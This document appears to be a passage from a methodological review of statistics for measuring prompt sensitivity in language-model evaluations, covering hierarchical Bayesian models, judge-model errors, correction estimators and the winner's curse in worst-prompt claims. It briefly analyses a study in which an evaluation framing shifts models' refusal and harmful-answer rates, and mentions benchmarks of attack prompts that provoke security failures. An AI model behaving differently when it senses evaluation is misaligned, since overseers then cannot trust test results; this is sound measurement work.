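|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.8 points | 51% |
| 20 | 10.0 points | 67% |
| 60 | 5.9 points | 91% |

If the data left these three values of κ equally plausible, the probability would be their average, 70%.

Bayesians call the range inside the margin the *region of practical equivalence*. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compares ways of combining human and AI judgments, sets it at ±1 percentage point of accuracy.

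*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework for such models from the UK AI Security Institute, instead treats two models as equivalent, without using a margin, if the narrower of their two 95% posterior intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A small sample for one model makes this rule easier to satisfy because it widens that model's interval. If one model's interval runs from 48% to 52% and another's, based on a few answers, from 25% to 75%, the rule declares them equivalent even though their rates could differ by more than 20 points. It is safer to compute the difference between the two rates in every posterior draw and compare it with a margin.

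### Adding questions and models

Most studies cover several questions and models, so the rate for a wording depends on more than the wording. A logistic model handles this by adding up effects on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of "yes" = overall level + question effect + wording effect + model effect.

Each group of effects comes from its own bell curve with mean zero, and the model estimates each curve's width from the data. The width of the wording curve has the same role as κ in the simpler model. If the researcher writes separate paraphrases for each question, each wording effect applies to only one question, because the second paraphrase of one question is unrelated to the second paraphrase of another.

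The simple sum assumes that a wording shifts every question and every model by the same amount. Extra terms, called *interactions*, let the shift vary. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits a similar model to sentiment scores, with effects for brand, language, provider and prompt but no interactions. It warns that the leftover variance is therefore not just run-to-run noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of right and wrong answers into question difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run noise, and treats its figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

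Splitting the variance can reveal differences that don't show up in averages. NIST's *New Report* describes logistic models of this kind for 22 language models. The language models scored about 83% on average on two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about formal fallacies. On the table task, answers to the same question were more consistent from run to run than on the fallacy task, but scores differed more between questions.

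Refusals need a flexible model because many requests get the same response nearly every time. Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern in the GAIA web-search tasks, where language models usually passed all their attempts at a task or failed them all. A statistical model that gave each task its own rate from a Beta distribution predicted the data better than one that didn't. A Beta distribution can represent rates clustered near 0 and 1 because it is U-shaped when both its parameters, μκ and (1 − μ)κ, are below 1.

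### Why the Bayesian interval came out narrower

Burnat and Davidson used a logistic model to check whether instruct training changed the effect of the evaluation framing. The framing raised the log-odds of refusal by 0.48 in the instruct version and by 0 in the base version, so the estimated change is 0.48. They did the same for harmful answers, meaning answers that complied with a harmful request. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

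| Method | Change for refusals | Change for harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with clustered standard errors | 0.48 (0.00 to 0.96) | −0.99 (−1.85 to −0.13) |
| Bayesian model with an effect for each request | 0.67 (0.39 to 0.94) | −1.15 (−1.80 to −0.51) |

The Bayesian estimates are further from zero than the regression estimates, partly because they describe the shift for a single request. The regression averages over requests with very different refusal rates, which shrinks the estimated shift in log-odds.

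Burnat and Davidson give two reasons for the narrower intervals. First, the Bayesian model assumes that the requests' baseline rates follow a bell curve, which is a stronger assumption than clustered standard errors require. Second, they approximated the posterior with a simpler curve instead of sampling from it, and such approximations tend to understate uncertainty in small samples.

The approximation is probably the main reason. The change of 0.48 depends on four refusal rates, each based on 280 answers. If all these answers were independent, its standard error would be about 0.26, and allowing requests to differ would raise it. The standard error from the Bayesian model is 0.14, close to the 0.12 that would result if three of the four rates were known exactly. For harmful answers, the standard error would be about 0.45 with four uncertain rates and 0.32 with only one, and the model's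 is 0.33. An approximation that ignores correlations between the coefficients produces standard errors of about this size.

The Bayesian model also assumes that the framing shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every request, although the refusal rate fell for three requests. A fuller model would give each request its own framing effect and its own paraphrase effect. Comparing the spread of the two effects would help show whether the framing matters more than ordinary rewording.

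Twenty requests are too few to estimate all this well. For that reason, Burnat and Davidson chose the clustered regression as their main model in advance, and they plan to add a model with request effects once they have 480 requests. But clustered standard errors are also unreliable with 20 clusters. When they bootstrapped whole requests, the p-value rose from 0.050 to 0.062 for refusals and from 0.025 to 0.18 for harmful answers, though they attribute the second rise to unstable error estimates for rare events. All the methods show a change in the same direction, but the Bayesian intervals are poor evidence of its size.

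### Grouping similar prompts

Researchers don't always know which prompts are variants of one another. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) infers the groups from the text. It turns each prompt into an embedding and merges the most similar prompts step by step. Its statistical model tries many possible numbers of groups and gives more weight to those that fit the answers better. All prompts in a group share one success rate, and the overall score is the unweighted average of these rates, so ten near-copies of an attack together count as much as one distinct attack.

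They tested this on four sets of prompts designed to provoke security failures, with 25 answers per prompt from each of two small models. On prompts left out of the fitting, prediction error was 4–73% lower than with methods that ignored the groups. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the amount of independent evidence by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The method still depends on the embedding. For one model and one set of prompts, the estimated success rate was 67% (interval 64–69%) with one embedding and 73% (70–76%) with another. The intervals don't overlap, so they leave out the uncertainty about which prompts belong together. The method is also limited for wording experiments because it gives all prompts in a group the same success rate, which assumes that paraphrasing within a group has no effect. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest a future extension that lets rates vary within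 groups, which would make it possible to measure that effect.

### Many comparisons, few wordings

Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all the rates together. This is partly true, because pooling raises the threshold for calling two wordings different. Suppose a researcher calls them different when the 95% posterior interval for their difference excludes zero. Without pooling, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. With pooling and κ = 20, it must exceed about 3.4 standard errors if each wording has ten draws, and 2.1 if each has 100. Tukey's method requires 3.16 for ten wordings. If wording has no effect, the data also tend to raise the estimate of κ, which raises the threshold further.

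But a hierarchical model doesn't guarantee a limit on false positives, and the accuracy of its threshold depends on its estimate of κ. With few wordings, that estimate depends heavily on the prior. If a researcher knew the rates of five wordings exactly and their standard deviation was 10 points, the true standard deviation across all wordings could plausibly be from 6 to 29 points, even if the rates follow a bell curve. With 20 wordings, the range is about 8 to 15 points. Drawing more answers per wording doesn't narrow these ranges, because they already assume the rates are known exactly.

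Luettgau and colleagues answer the complaint that priors are subjective by noting that priors are stated openly, so others can criticize them. In their model comparing coding with reasoning questions, the prior for the standard deviation between the two domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points near a rate of 50%. They call such priors mildly informative, but the measured rates were 47% and 84%, much further apart than this prior suggests. The prior did little harm there because each domain had more than a thousand answers. In a wording study, a standard deviation of 0.1, which is typical under this prior, would move the estimate for a wording with 4 "yes" answers in 10 from 40% to about 69%, nearly the common mean. A researcher with few wordings should therefore refit the model with several reasonable priors and report how much the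 answer changes.

Shrinkage can also make results look more reliable than they are. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful when each run is expensive, but a strong prior would also keep wrong estimates stable.

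Opinion is divided on whether to use Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) keeps its software frequentist, meaning based on error rates over repeated experiments, but concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

Pooling also assumes that the wordings are *exchangeable*, meaning here that they resemble random samples from one population. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which tests a method for ending evaluations early, pools several comparisons and uses shrinkage to settle the undecided ones. The conclusion about an undecided comparison then depends partly on the others, which is reasonable only if the comparisons are alike.

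When one wording is unlike the rest, pooling can hide the effect the researcher is looking for. Suppose a new wording lowers the "yes" rate to 10% and gets 1 "yes" in 10 draws. With μ = 0.7 and κ = 20, the model estimates that wording's "yes" rate at 50%. With 10 "yes" answers in 100 draws, the estimate is 20%, still twice the true rate.

Messing treats prompt variants as exchangeable only if they keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. The three framings in the refusal study are deliberately different, so the Bayesian model should include a separate effect for each framing and pool only the paraphrases.

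## Misread answers: errors in extraction and in judging equivalence

In the refusal study, Burnat and Davidson had another model read each answer and decide whether it was a refusal. Almost every experiment on wording similarly uses a program or a model to turn text into a "yes", a letter or a verdict. If this *reader* makes more mistakes with one wording than with another, the recorded answers will differ even when the real ones don't. None of the tests described so far can distinguish such a difference from a real change in the answers.

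### Twelve templates, scored in two ways

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and requested answer format, but the questions stayed the same. All the models ran at temperature 0. The team scored the answers first with the usual fixed rules and then with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question and decided whether the model's response matched the correct answer.

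For multiple-choice questions, the fixed rule was *log-likelihood scoring*. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and takes the highest as the answer, without looking at any text the model writes. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under this rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge. Twelve values that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the figure is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

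An accuracy of 25% is chance level with four options, and the requested format is a likely cause. One template asks for a reply that starts with "I have chosen option". A model that complies starts with "I", so all four letters have tiny probabilities as the first token, and the most probable letter may have little to do with the model's choice. Using token probabilities removes sampling noise, but it only helps if the answer comes first.

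The team also ranked the models under each template and computed the average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the order never changes. For the last column, three students took one model per benchmark and marked its answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, fixed rule | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
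|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

A fixed rule can work, as it does for MATH, where a program extracts the final answer from a marked box and simplifies the algebra before comparing it with the correct answer. The rule for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the correct answer is "50 years".

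Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy, and it also holds for two older models. Llama-2's standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when the judge replaced the fixed rule.

The conclusion goes too far for single questions. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of the hand-marked questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right under at least one template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 48% did. These changes mostly cancelled out in the averages. Some may come from nearly tied answers, which can flip at temperature 0. On MATH, the team changed the worked examples in the prompt along with the template, so the changes there can't be attributed to wording alone.

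A second weakness of log-likelihood scoring is that an option's probability depends on how the option is phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a method that scores each option by its most probable paraphrase. On the ARC questions, this narrowed the gaps between language versions of the test by 1.5 to 2.5 points. The method raised the scores of right and wrong options by similar amounts, so it didn't favour the wrong ones.

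### When a paraphrase changes the format

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, wrote five variants of each of 150 queries and gave them to five small models at temperature 0. For queries that ask for a bare label or a single letter, only about 22% of the answers to the variants contained the correct label as a whole word. The rest were often conversational prose, which exact matching marks as wrong. The type of task predicted this loss of format better than the choice of model did.

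The 22% reflects wrong labels as well as format, since a reply with the wrong label also fails the match. To isolate the effect of rewording, a researcher would compare it with the same rate for the original queries. If a variant no longer asks clearly for a bare label, prose is a reasonable reply.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measure changes in format separately from changes in the answer. They asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and to reply in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. They ran one original prompt and three paraphrases three times each. Llama-3-8B produced readable JSON 95% of the time with the original prompt and 15% of the time with one paraphrase. When they instead looked for the category anywhere in the text, the two prompts gave the same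 category for 83% of the items. A program that accepted only JSON would have discarded most of the answers to that paraphrase.

Their rerun baseline seems to have the same problem. For Olmo-3, three runs of the identical prompt gave the same category for only 34.0% of the items. But all three runs contained readable JSON for only 34.7% of the items, and among those the category matched 98% of the time. The low agreement therefore mostly reflects missing JSON rather than changes in the model's choice of category.

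### How reading errors change a comparison

Let p be the true "yes" rate. The reader's *sensitivity* s is the share of true "yes" answers that it records as "yes" (this has nothing to do with prompt sensitivity). Its *specificity* c is the share of other answers that it correctly records as something else. The recorded "yes" rate is then

ps + (1 − p)(1 − c).

If the reader's s and c are the same for both wordings, the (1 − c) terms cancel, and the recorded difference equals the true difference times s + c − 1. This factor, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for one that guesses.

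Suppose the true rates are 50% and 60%, and the reader is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer. J is then 0.8, so the 10-point difference shrinks to 8 points. Detecting it takes about 605 draws per wording instead of 385, close to the 1/J² increase that the sample-size formula suggests. Near 0% or 100% the increase is larger, because errors also pull the rates towards the middle, where answers vary more. For the Fisher pair, a reader that is right 95% of the time raises the number of draws per wording from 210 to about 360, well above the 1.23-fold increase that 1/J² predicts.

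Errors that differ between wordings are worse, because they can create an effect or hide one.

| True "yes" rates | Reading errors | Recorded rates | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10% of all answers, both wordings | 50.0% and 58.0% | 8.0 points |
| 70% and 70% | 2% of "yes" answers under A, 10% under B | 68.6% and 63.0% | 5.6 points |
| 70% and 70% | 2% of all answers under A, 10% under B | 69.2% and 66.0% | 3.2 points |
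| 60% and 70% | 2% of "yes" answers under A, 16% under B | 58.8% and 58.8% | None |

In the second row, wording has no effect, yet the chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.008 with 1,000 draws of each wording. More draws make the false effect look more certain. A rerun baseline, which compares two batches of answers to one wording, doesn't reveal the problem because the reader makes the same errors in both batches.

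Errors that fall mainly in one group can greatly distort an estimated effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which language models label the patients' reports of side effects. The drug's true effect was a regression coefficient of 1.0. Random errors shrank the estimate to 0.62. An annotator that missed side effects mainly in the treated group gave 0.37, and one that missed them mainly in the control group gave 1.43.

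The easiest check is to count the unreadable answers separately for each wording, then compute each "yes" rate twice, treating every unreadable answer first as "no" and then as "yes". If the errors in the second row of the table were all unreadable answers, the true rate would lie between 68.6% and 70% for wording A and between 63% and 70% for B. These ranges overlap, so the data wouldn't establish a difference. Dropping the unreadable answers is safe only if "yes" and "no" answers are equally likely to be unreadable.

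### A scorer that does worse on some prompts

Counting unreadable answers won't catch an automatic reader that returns a confident but wrong label. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied this with questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. Six models answered them under six prompts, some of which pressed the models to commit to an answer. An automatic scorer flagged answers containing unsupported claims, using rules for clear cases and a judge model for ambiguous ones.

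In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer agreed with a reference rater 92% of the time, which most studies would report as adequate validation. But the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 1 of 38 under one prompt to 7 of 21 under another. With so few answers per prompt, even this gap isn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A second sample gave clearer evidence because the rater labelled answers to the same 300 combinations of model and question under several prompts. Based on the scorer's labels, a prompt that expressed certainty about the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral request to reconsider. Based on the rater's labels, the increase was 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8), so the scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (1.3 to 12.8).

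The reference rater was a language model, Mistral Large 3. A second model gave the same 2.3 points and disagreed with the first on fewer than 5% of the labels, but two models could make the same mistakes. The data therefore show that the scorer and the raters disagree more under one prompt than under another, but they are weaker evidence about whether the scorer or the raters are right.

### Asking a judge whether two answers mean the same

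For free text, a researcher can show a judge model the question and two answers and ask whether the answers mean the same thing. A judge may detect a difference in dose that embedding similarity misses. The researcher needs to specify what counts as the same meaning. Hua and colleagues, who compared each response with a known correct answer, told the judge to ignore any explanation and not to answer the question.

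The share of pairs that the judge calls the same is a *consistency rate*. The formula for "yes" rates also applies here, with p now being the share of pairs that really match. Suppose 90% of pairs match, both among reruns of one wording and across two wordings. The judge recognizes 97% of the matching pairs among reruns but only 90% across wordings, because answers to different wordings differ more in length and style. If it also wrongly accepts 10% of the pairs that don't match, the consistency rates are 88.3% and 82.0%. The judge's errors alone produce this 6-point gap, which the researcher would mistake for an effect of wording.

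Like similarity scores, these verdicts are not independent, because one misunderstood answer can make the verdict wrong for every pair that includes it. Suppose all 20 answers in a batch mean the same thing, but each has a 5% chance of being worded so that the judge can't match it with any other. The measured consistency then averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points between batches. Treating the 190 verdicts on a batch as independent would give a standard error of only 2.2 points.

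The remedy is again to resample or shuffle whole answers. Alternatively, the judge can classify each answer separately, for example by whether it recommends a statin. Each answer then gets one verdict, so a mistake counts only once, and the tests for "yes" rates apply.

The reliability of judges varies by task and by model. Hua and colleagues measured agreement between the judge and the students on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge but 0.67 on NarrativeQA, whose answers are free text. Switching to GPT-4o-mini as the judge made little difference for most models. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

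Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) point out in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* that a judge's verdict on the same answer can also vary from one query to the next. Repeating the query averages out this random variation but does not remove any consistent error.

### Correcting the rates with hand labels

To measure s and c, people have to label some of the answers. They should do this for each wording, without knowing which wording produced an answer or what the reader recorded. The researcher can then work backwards from the recorded rate q to the true one:

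p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, a 1978 method from medical screening. In the example with a false 5.6-point gap, c is 1, so the corrected rates are 0.686/0.98 and 0.630/0.90, both 70%.

The correction adds uncertainty, because s and c are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

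[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²,

where n is the number of answers the judge reads, m₁ the number of hand-labelled "yes" answers and m₀ the number of other hand-labelled answers. With 1,000 draws and 100 hand-labelled "yes" answers per wording, the standard error of the difference in the example rises from 2.1 to 3.4 points. Unlimited draws would only lower it to 2.5 points, since most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

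Dividing by s + c − 1 makes the estimate unstable when the reader is poor. Even with a fairly good reader, a small sample of labels leaves the estimate imprecise. Crayton used 48 labelled answers per prompt to correct another comparison, in which the scorer had measured an 11.3-point effect and the rater a 7.0-point effect. The corrected effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

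Using one set of labels for both wordings reduces the labeling work, but it assumes that the reader makes the same errors on both. In the example, correcting with a pooled sensitivity of 94% widens the false gap from 5.6 points to 6.0.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a severe example of this problem when a judge compares two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

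| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction leads to a confident choice of the wrong model. The last method gets the direction right but exaggerates the lead, and its interval excludes the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each side of a comparison, along with the difference between the two and their confidence intervals, and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between the sides. A wording experiment should therefore report J separately for each wording.

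### Prediction-powered inference

The method in the last row of the table uses the labels directly instead of the error rates. People label a random sample of the draws, and the researcher subtracts the reader's "yes" rate on that sample from theirs, then adds the difference to the reader's rate on all the other draws. For wording B in the example, suppose people find 140 "yes" answers in 200 draws and the reader finds 126. The difference is 7 percentage points, so the recorded 63% becomes 70%.

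The weighted version, often called PPI++, can be written as

hand-labelled rate + λ × (reader's rate on the other draws − reader's rate on the labelled draws).

*Noisy but Valid* (2026), which tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, gives the estimator in this form. With λ = 1 it is the simple version, and with λ = 0 it ignores the reader. The researcher picks the λ that minimizes the variance, so a useless reader gets a weight near zero and does little harm. For wording B, with 200 labelled draws and 1,000 others, the standard errors are:

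| Method | Standard error of the "yes" rate |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 3.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 2.0 points |

Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found the weighted version more efficient than Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen estimate can be less precise than an estimate from its hand labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that if a reader is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, the correction can't beat hand labels alone unless that accuracy is above about 85%, however many answers the reader processes. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough for the correction to improve on hand labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

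One advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that the labelled sample may contain a different mix of "yes" and "no" answers from the rest, as long as s and c are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the draws, or weights that make up for uneven sampling. In an experiment from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the labelled sample's share of correct answers varied from 30% to 70%. The average error of Rogan-Gladen stayed below 0.7 points, while that of the calibration method the paper proposes reached 14 points in either direction.

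Labeling only the difficult answers is unsafe with either method, because their error rates may differ from those of other answers. When Crayton sampled mostly difficult answers, 67% of the scorer's flags under the neutral prompt were correct, compared with 96% in the balanced sample.

### Resampling labels and answers together

A confidence interval for the corrected difference has to include uncertainty from both the labels and the draws. A bootstrap can do this by resampling the hand-labelled answers and the remaining answers separately for each wording, then recomputing the corrected "yes" rate each time. If the same questions were asked in both wordings, the researcher should resample questions and keep each question's answers to both wordings together, as in Fiedler's comparisons of models.

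The bootstrap also handles rates of 100% poorly here, because a reader that made no mistakes in the labelled sample makes none in any resample. Lee and colleagues calculate their interval with a formula instead, and they reduce the problem by adding one correct and one incorrect reading to each type of label, so that 100 out of 100 becomes 101 out of 102.

All these corrections assume the hand labels are correct. On NarrativeQA, the three students who marked the answers for Hua and colleagues agreed with one another only slightly more than the judge agreed with their majority vote (0.69 against 0.67). When people disagree that much about whether an answer is right, a corrected rate estimates what these particular labellers would say.

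## Published findings of prompt sensitivity, checked for sampling noise

Most published figures for prompt sensitivity include sampling noise because they come from studies that asked a model each wording only once. To judge such a figure, a reader needs to know how many wordings the researchers tried, how many answers they drew for each and at what temperature. The reader also needs to know whether they reran identical prompts, which test they used and whether they corrected for multiple comparisons.

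### Three older claims

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced FormatSpread in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. FormatSpread searches for the best and worst ways to format a prompt. A grammar defines the formats a user might plausibly choose, and a search algorithm uses the scores so far to decide which one to test next. The largest gap Sclar, Choi and colleagues found between equivalent formats was 76 percentage points of accuracy, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that reviews this literature.

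*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) varied the instructions themselves. According to Sadrieh, it evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

A changed ranking, like a changed score, is weak evidence of prompt sensitivity unless it is compared with reruns of the same prompt. If two models differ by 1 percentage point in true accuracy and each answers the same 1,000 questions once, with difficulty spread evenly, sampling noise alone puts the worse model ahead in 29% of runs. Two runs would then rank the models differently 41% of the time.

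The third claim is a 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings of a query for Llama-2-70B-chat, a Meta model that is now several generations old. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took a condensed set of everyday user queries, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and checked the paraphrases by hand. A judge model scored each Llama answer by its probability of beating GPT-4 Turbo's answer. Across queries, the best of each query's eleven scores averaged 54.9, the worst averaged 9.4, and all eleven averaged 29.2.

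### How far apart equal wordings look

Suppose twelve prompt templates are equally good, and a researcher runs each once on the same 200 questions. Let the model's probability of a right answer, p, vary evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of one answer's score, p(1 − p), then averages 1/6, so each template's score has a standard error of √(1/(6 × 200)), or 2.9 percentage points. Differences in question difficulty don't add to this error, because every template is run on the same questions.

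The highest of twelve values from a bell curve lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest lies 1.63 below it. Even when all the templates are equally good, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is therefore 3.26 standard errors, or about 9 points. The gap grows with the number of templates and shrinks with the number of questions.

| Equally good templates | 200 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
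|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 6.7 points | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 12 | 9.4 points | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 50 | 13.0 points | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |

The 76-point gap in FormatSpread is far outside this range. Even if a thousand equivalent formats were each scored on only 100 questions, with the largest possible standard error of 5 points, their scores would typically span about 32 points. The gap must have another cause, but that cause may not be a change in what the model would answer, since Hua and colleagues traced similar gaps to the scoring rule.

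For smaller gaps, a researcher can subtract the noise variance from the observed variance. If twelve template scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and the noise in each is 2.9 points, the true standard deviation is about √(4² − 2.9²) = 2.8 points. The templates' true rates would then span about 9 points instead of the observed 13. Estimating the noise requires either repeated draws or exact token probabilities.

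### Picking the extremes question by question

Cao and colleagues chose the best and worst wording separately for every query, which inflates the gap much more than comparing whole templates does. In the example with twelve equal templates, a question with success probability p gets at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹² and twelve right answers with probability p¹². Averaged over the questions, these give a "best" score of 12/13 (92.3%) and a "worst" score of 1/13 (7.7%), a gap of 85 points. The same answers give a 9-point gap when the researcher compares whole templates, because the noise then averages out over questions instead of widening the gap on each one.

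The 45-point gap therefore can't be judged without a baseline from rerunning the same prompt, which the paper lacks. The paper also omits error bars, on the ground that they matter less for a study of worst-case performance. If the model sampled its answers at an ordinary temperature, noise could account for much of the gap. If it always took the most likely token, reruns would mostly agree and the gap would be repeatable. Scoring eleven answers to one identical query in the same way would show how large a gap noise alone produces.

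The gap also depends on how many paraphrases the team wrote. Cao and colleagues report a gap of 16.3 points with two wordings and 45.5 with eleven, and they take the slowing growth as a sign that ten paraphrases are enough. But the gap between the highest and lowest values drawn from a bell curve grows in the same way. If it is 16.3 points for two values, it would be expected to reach 45.9 for eleven, whether the values differ by chance or because wording matters.

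Their attempts to identify the worst wording in advance failed, which is consistent with both real differences between wordings and sampling noise. The three Llama models shared the same worst wording for about 2% of queries, compared with 0.8% expected from independent random picks. The two Gemma models shared it for 13%, compared with 9% expected by chance. The team concludes that each model has its own worst wordings, but worst wordings picked by noise would also differ from model to model.

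The seven models' rankings of the wordings agreed more than unrelated rankings would, which points to some real effect. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, averaged 0.24 across all seven models, while seven unrelated rankings would average 1/7, or 0.14. Sampling noise in the models' own answers can't make them favour the same wordings, but noise in GPT-4 Turbo's answers could if it answered each wording afresh, because one poor answer from it would raise every model's score for that wording.

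### Checking the worst wording with fresh draws

Picking out an extreme result and reporting it from the same data exaggerates it, an effect often called the *winner's curse*. If twelve templates are equally accurate and each is tested on 200 questions, the lowest-scoring one looks about 4.7 points worse than it is. If a researcher runs that template again on the same questions, its expected score returns to the average.

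When wordings do differ, only part of the lowest score's shortfall is due to noise. Suppose the wordings' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, about the same as the noise. The lowest of twelve observed scores is then about 6.8 points below average, but that wording's true rate is only about 3.5 points below. The correct procedure is to choose the worst wording with one set of draws and estimate its rate with another. The new estimate is right on average for the chosen wording. It may still understate how bad the truly worst wording is, because the selection may have missed it. In this example, the truly worst wording would be 4.9 points below average.

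Sampling new answers to the same 200 questions removes only the sampling noise. A template may also do badly on these questions but well on others. In Sadrieh's experiments with four models, the interaction between the phrasing and the individual example accounted for 54% of the variability per example, and for more than 70% on some tasks. If each combination got only one randomly sampled answer, these percentages would include sampling noise. A single template was rarely best or worst on all examples. A researcher who wants to warn others against a wording should confirm the result on new questions too.

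The winner's curse can also make a remedy look effective. Cao and colleagues tried letting the model combine its token probabilities across all eleven wordings. The combined answer scored 31.4 for Llama-2-70B-chat, 22 points above the worst-case score of 9.4. But each query has only one combined answer, so that answer has no best or worst case. Answering one wording picked at random would score 29.2 on average, which is also about 20 points above the worst case. Compared with that average, combining the wordings gained about 2 points for this model and 3 for the 7-billion-parameter version, but lost 7 for the 13-billion version.

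### Studies from 2026

More recent studies differ widely in how well they separate wording from chance.

- Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a model rewrite three benchmarks twice, once by swapping in synonyms and once by rearranging the grammar, and tested 23 models.
- *Brittlebench*, whose variance split came up with the hierarchical models, applied 15 kinds of change, from typos to paraphrases, to six multiple-choice benchmarks.
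- Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 opinion questions that allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither", with five paraphrases of each.
- *AlienBench* is the check on the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.
- *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a robot's recorded movements carry out an instruction.
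- *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) measured how much more a coding agent reasons when its prompt includes phrases such as a request for maximum certainty.

| Study | Wordings | Answers to each | Rerun baseline | Test or interval | Larger than sampling noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 11 | 1 | No | None | Can't tell |
| Kostić and colleagues | 3 | 1, temperature 0 | No | McNemar and Wilcoxon, no correction reported | Yes for synonyms on MMLU |
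| *Brittlebench* | 16 | 1 | No | Bootstrap over benchmarks | Yes for typos, unclear for most paraphrases |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | 6 | 1, temperature 0 | No | Confidence intervals | Probably |
| *AlienBench* | 6 | 30 for the original, 10 for the others | No, but the spread of draws is known | Permutation test on rankings | Yes for two or three of five rewordings |
| *ROBORMBENCH* | Several | 1, and 10 in a check | Yes, on 300 cases | Comparison of standard deviations | Yes |
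| *Prompt-Induced Waste* | 4 or 5 per instruction | 3 | Controls of matched length | Preregistered comparisons | Yes |

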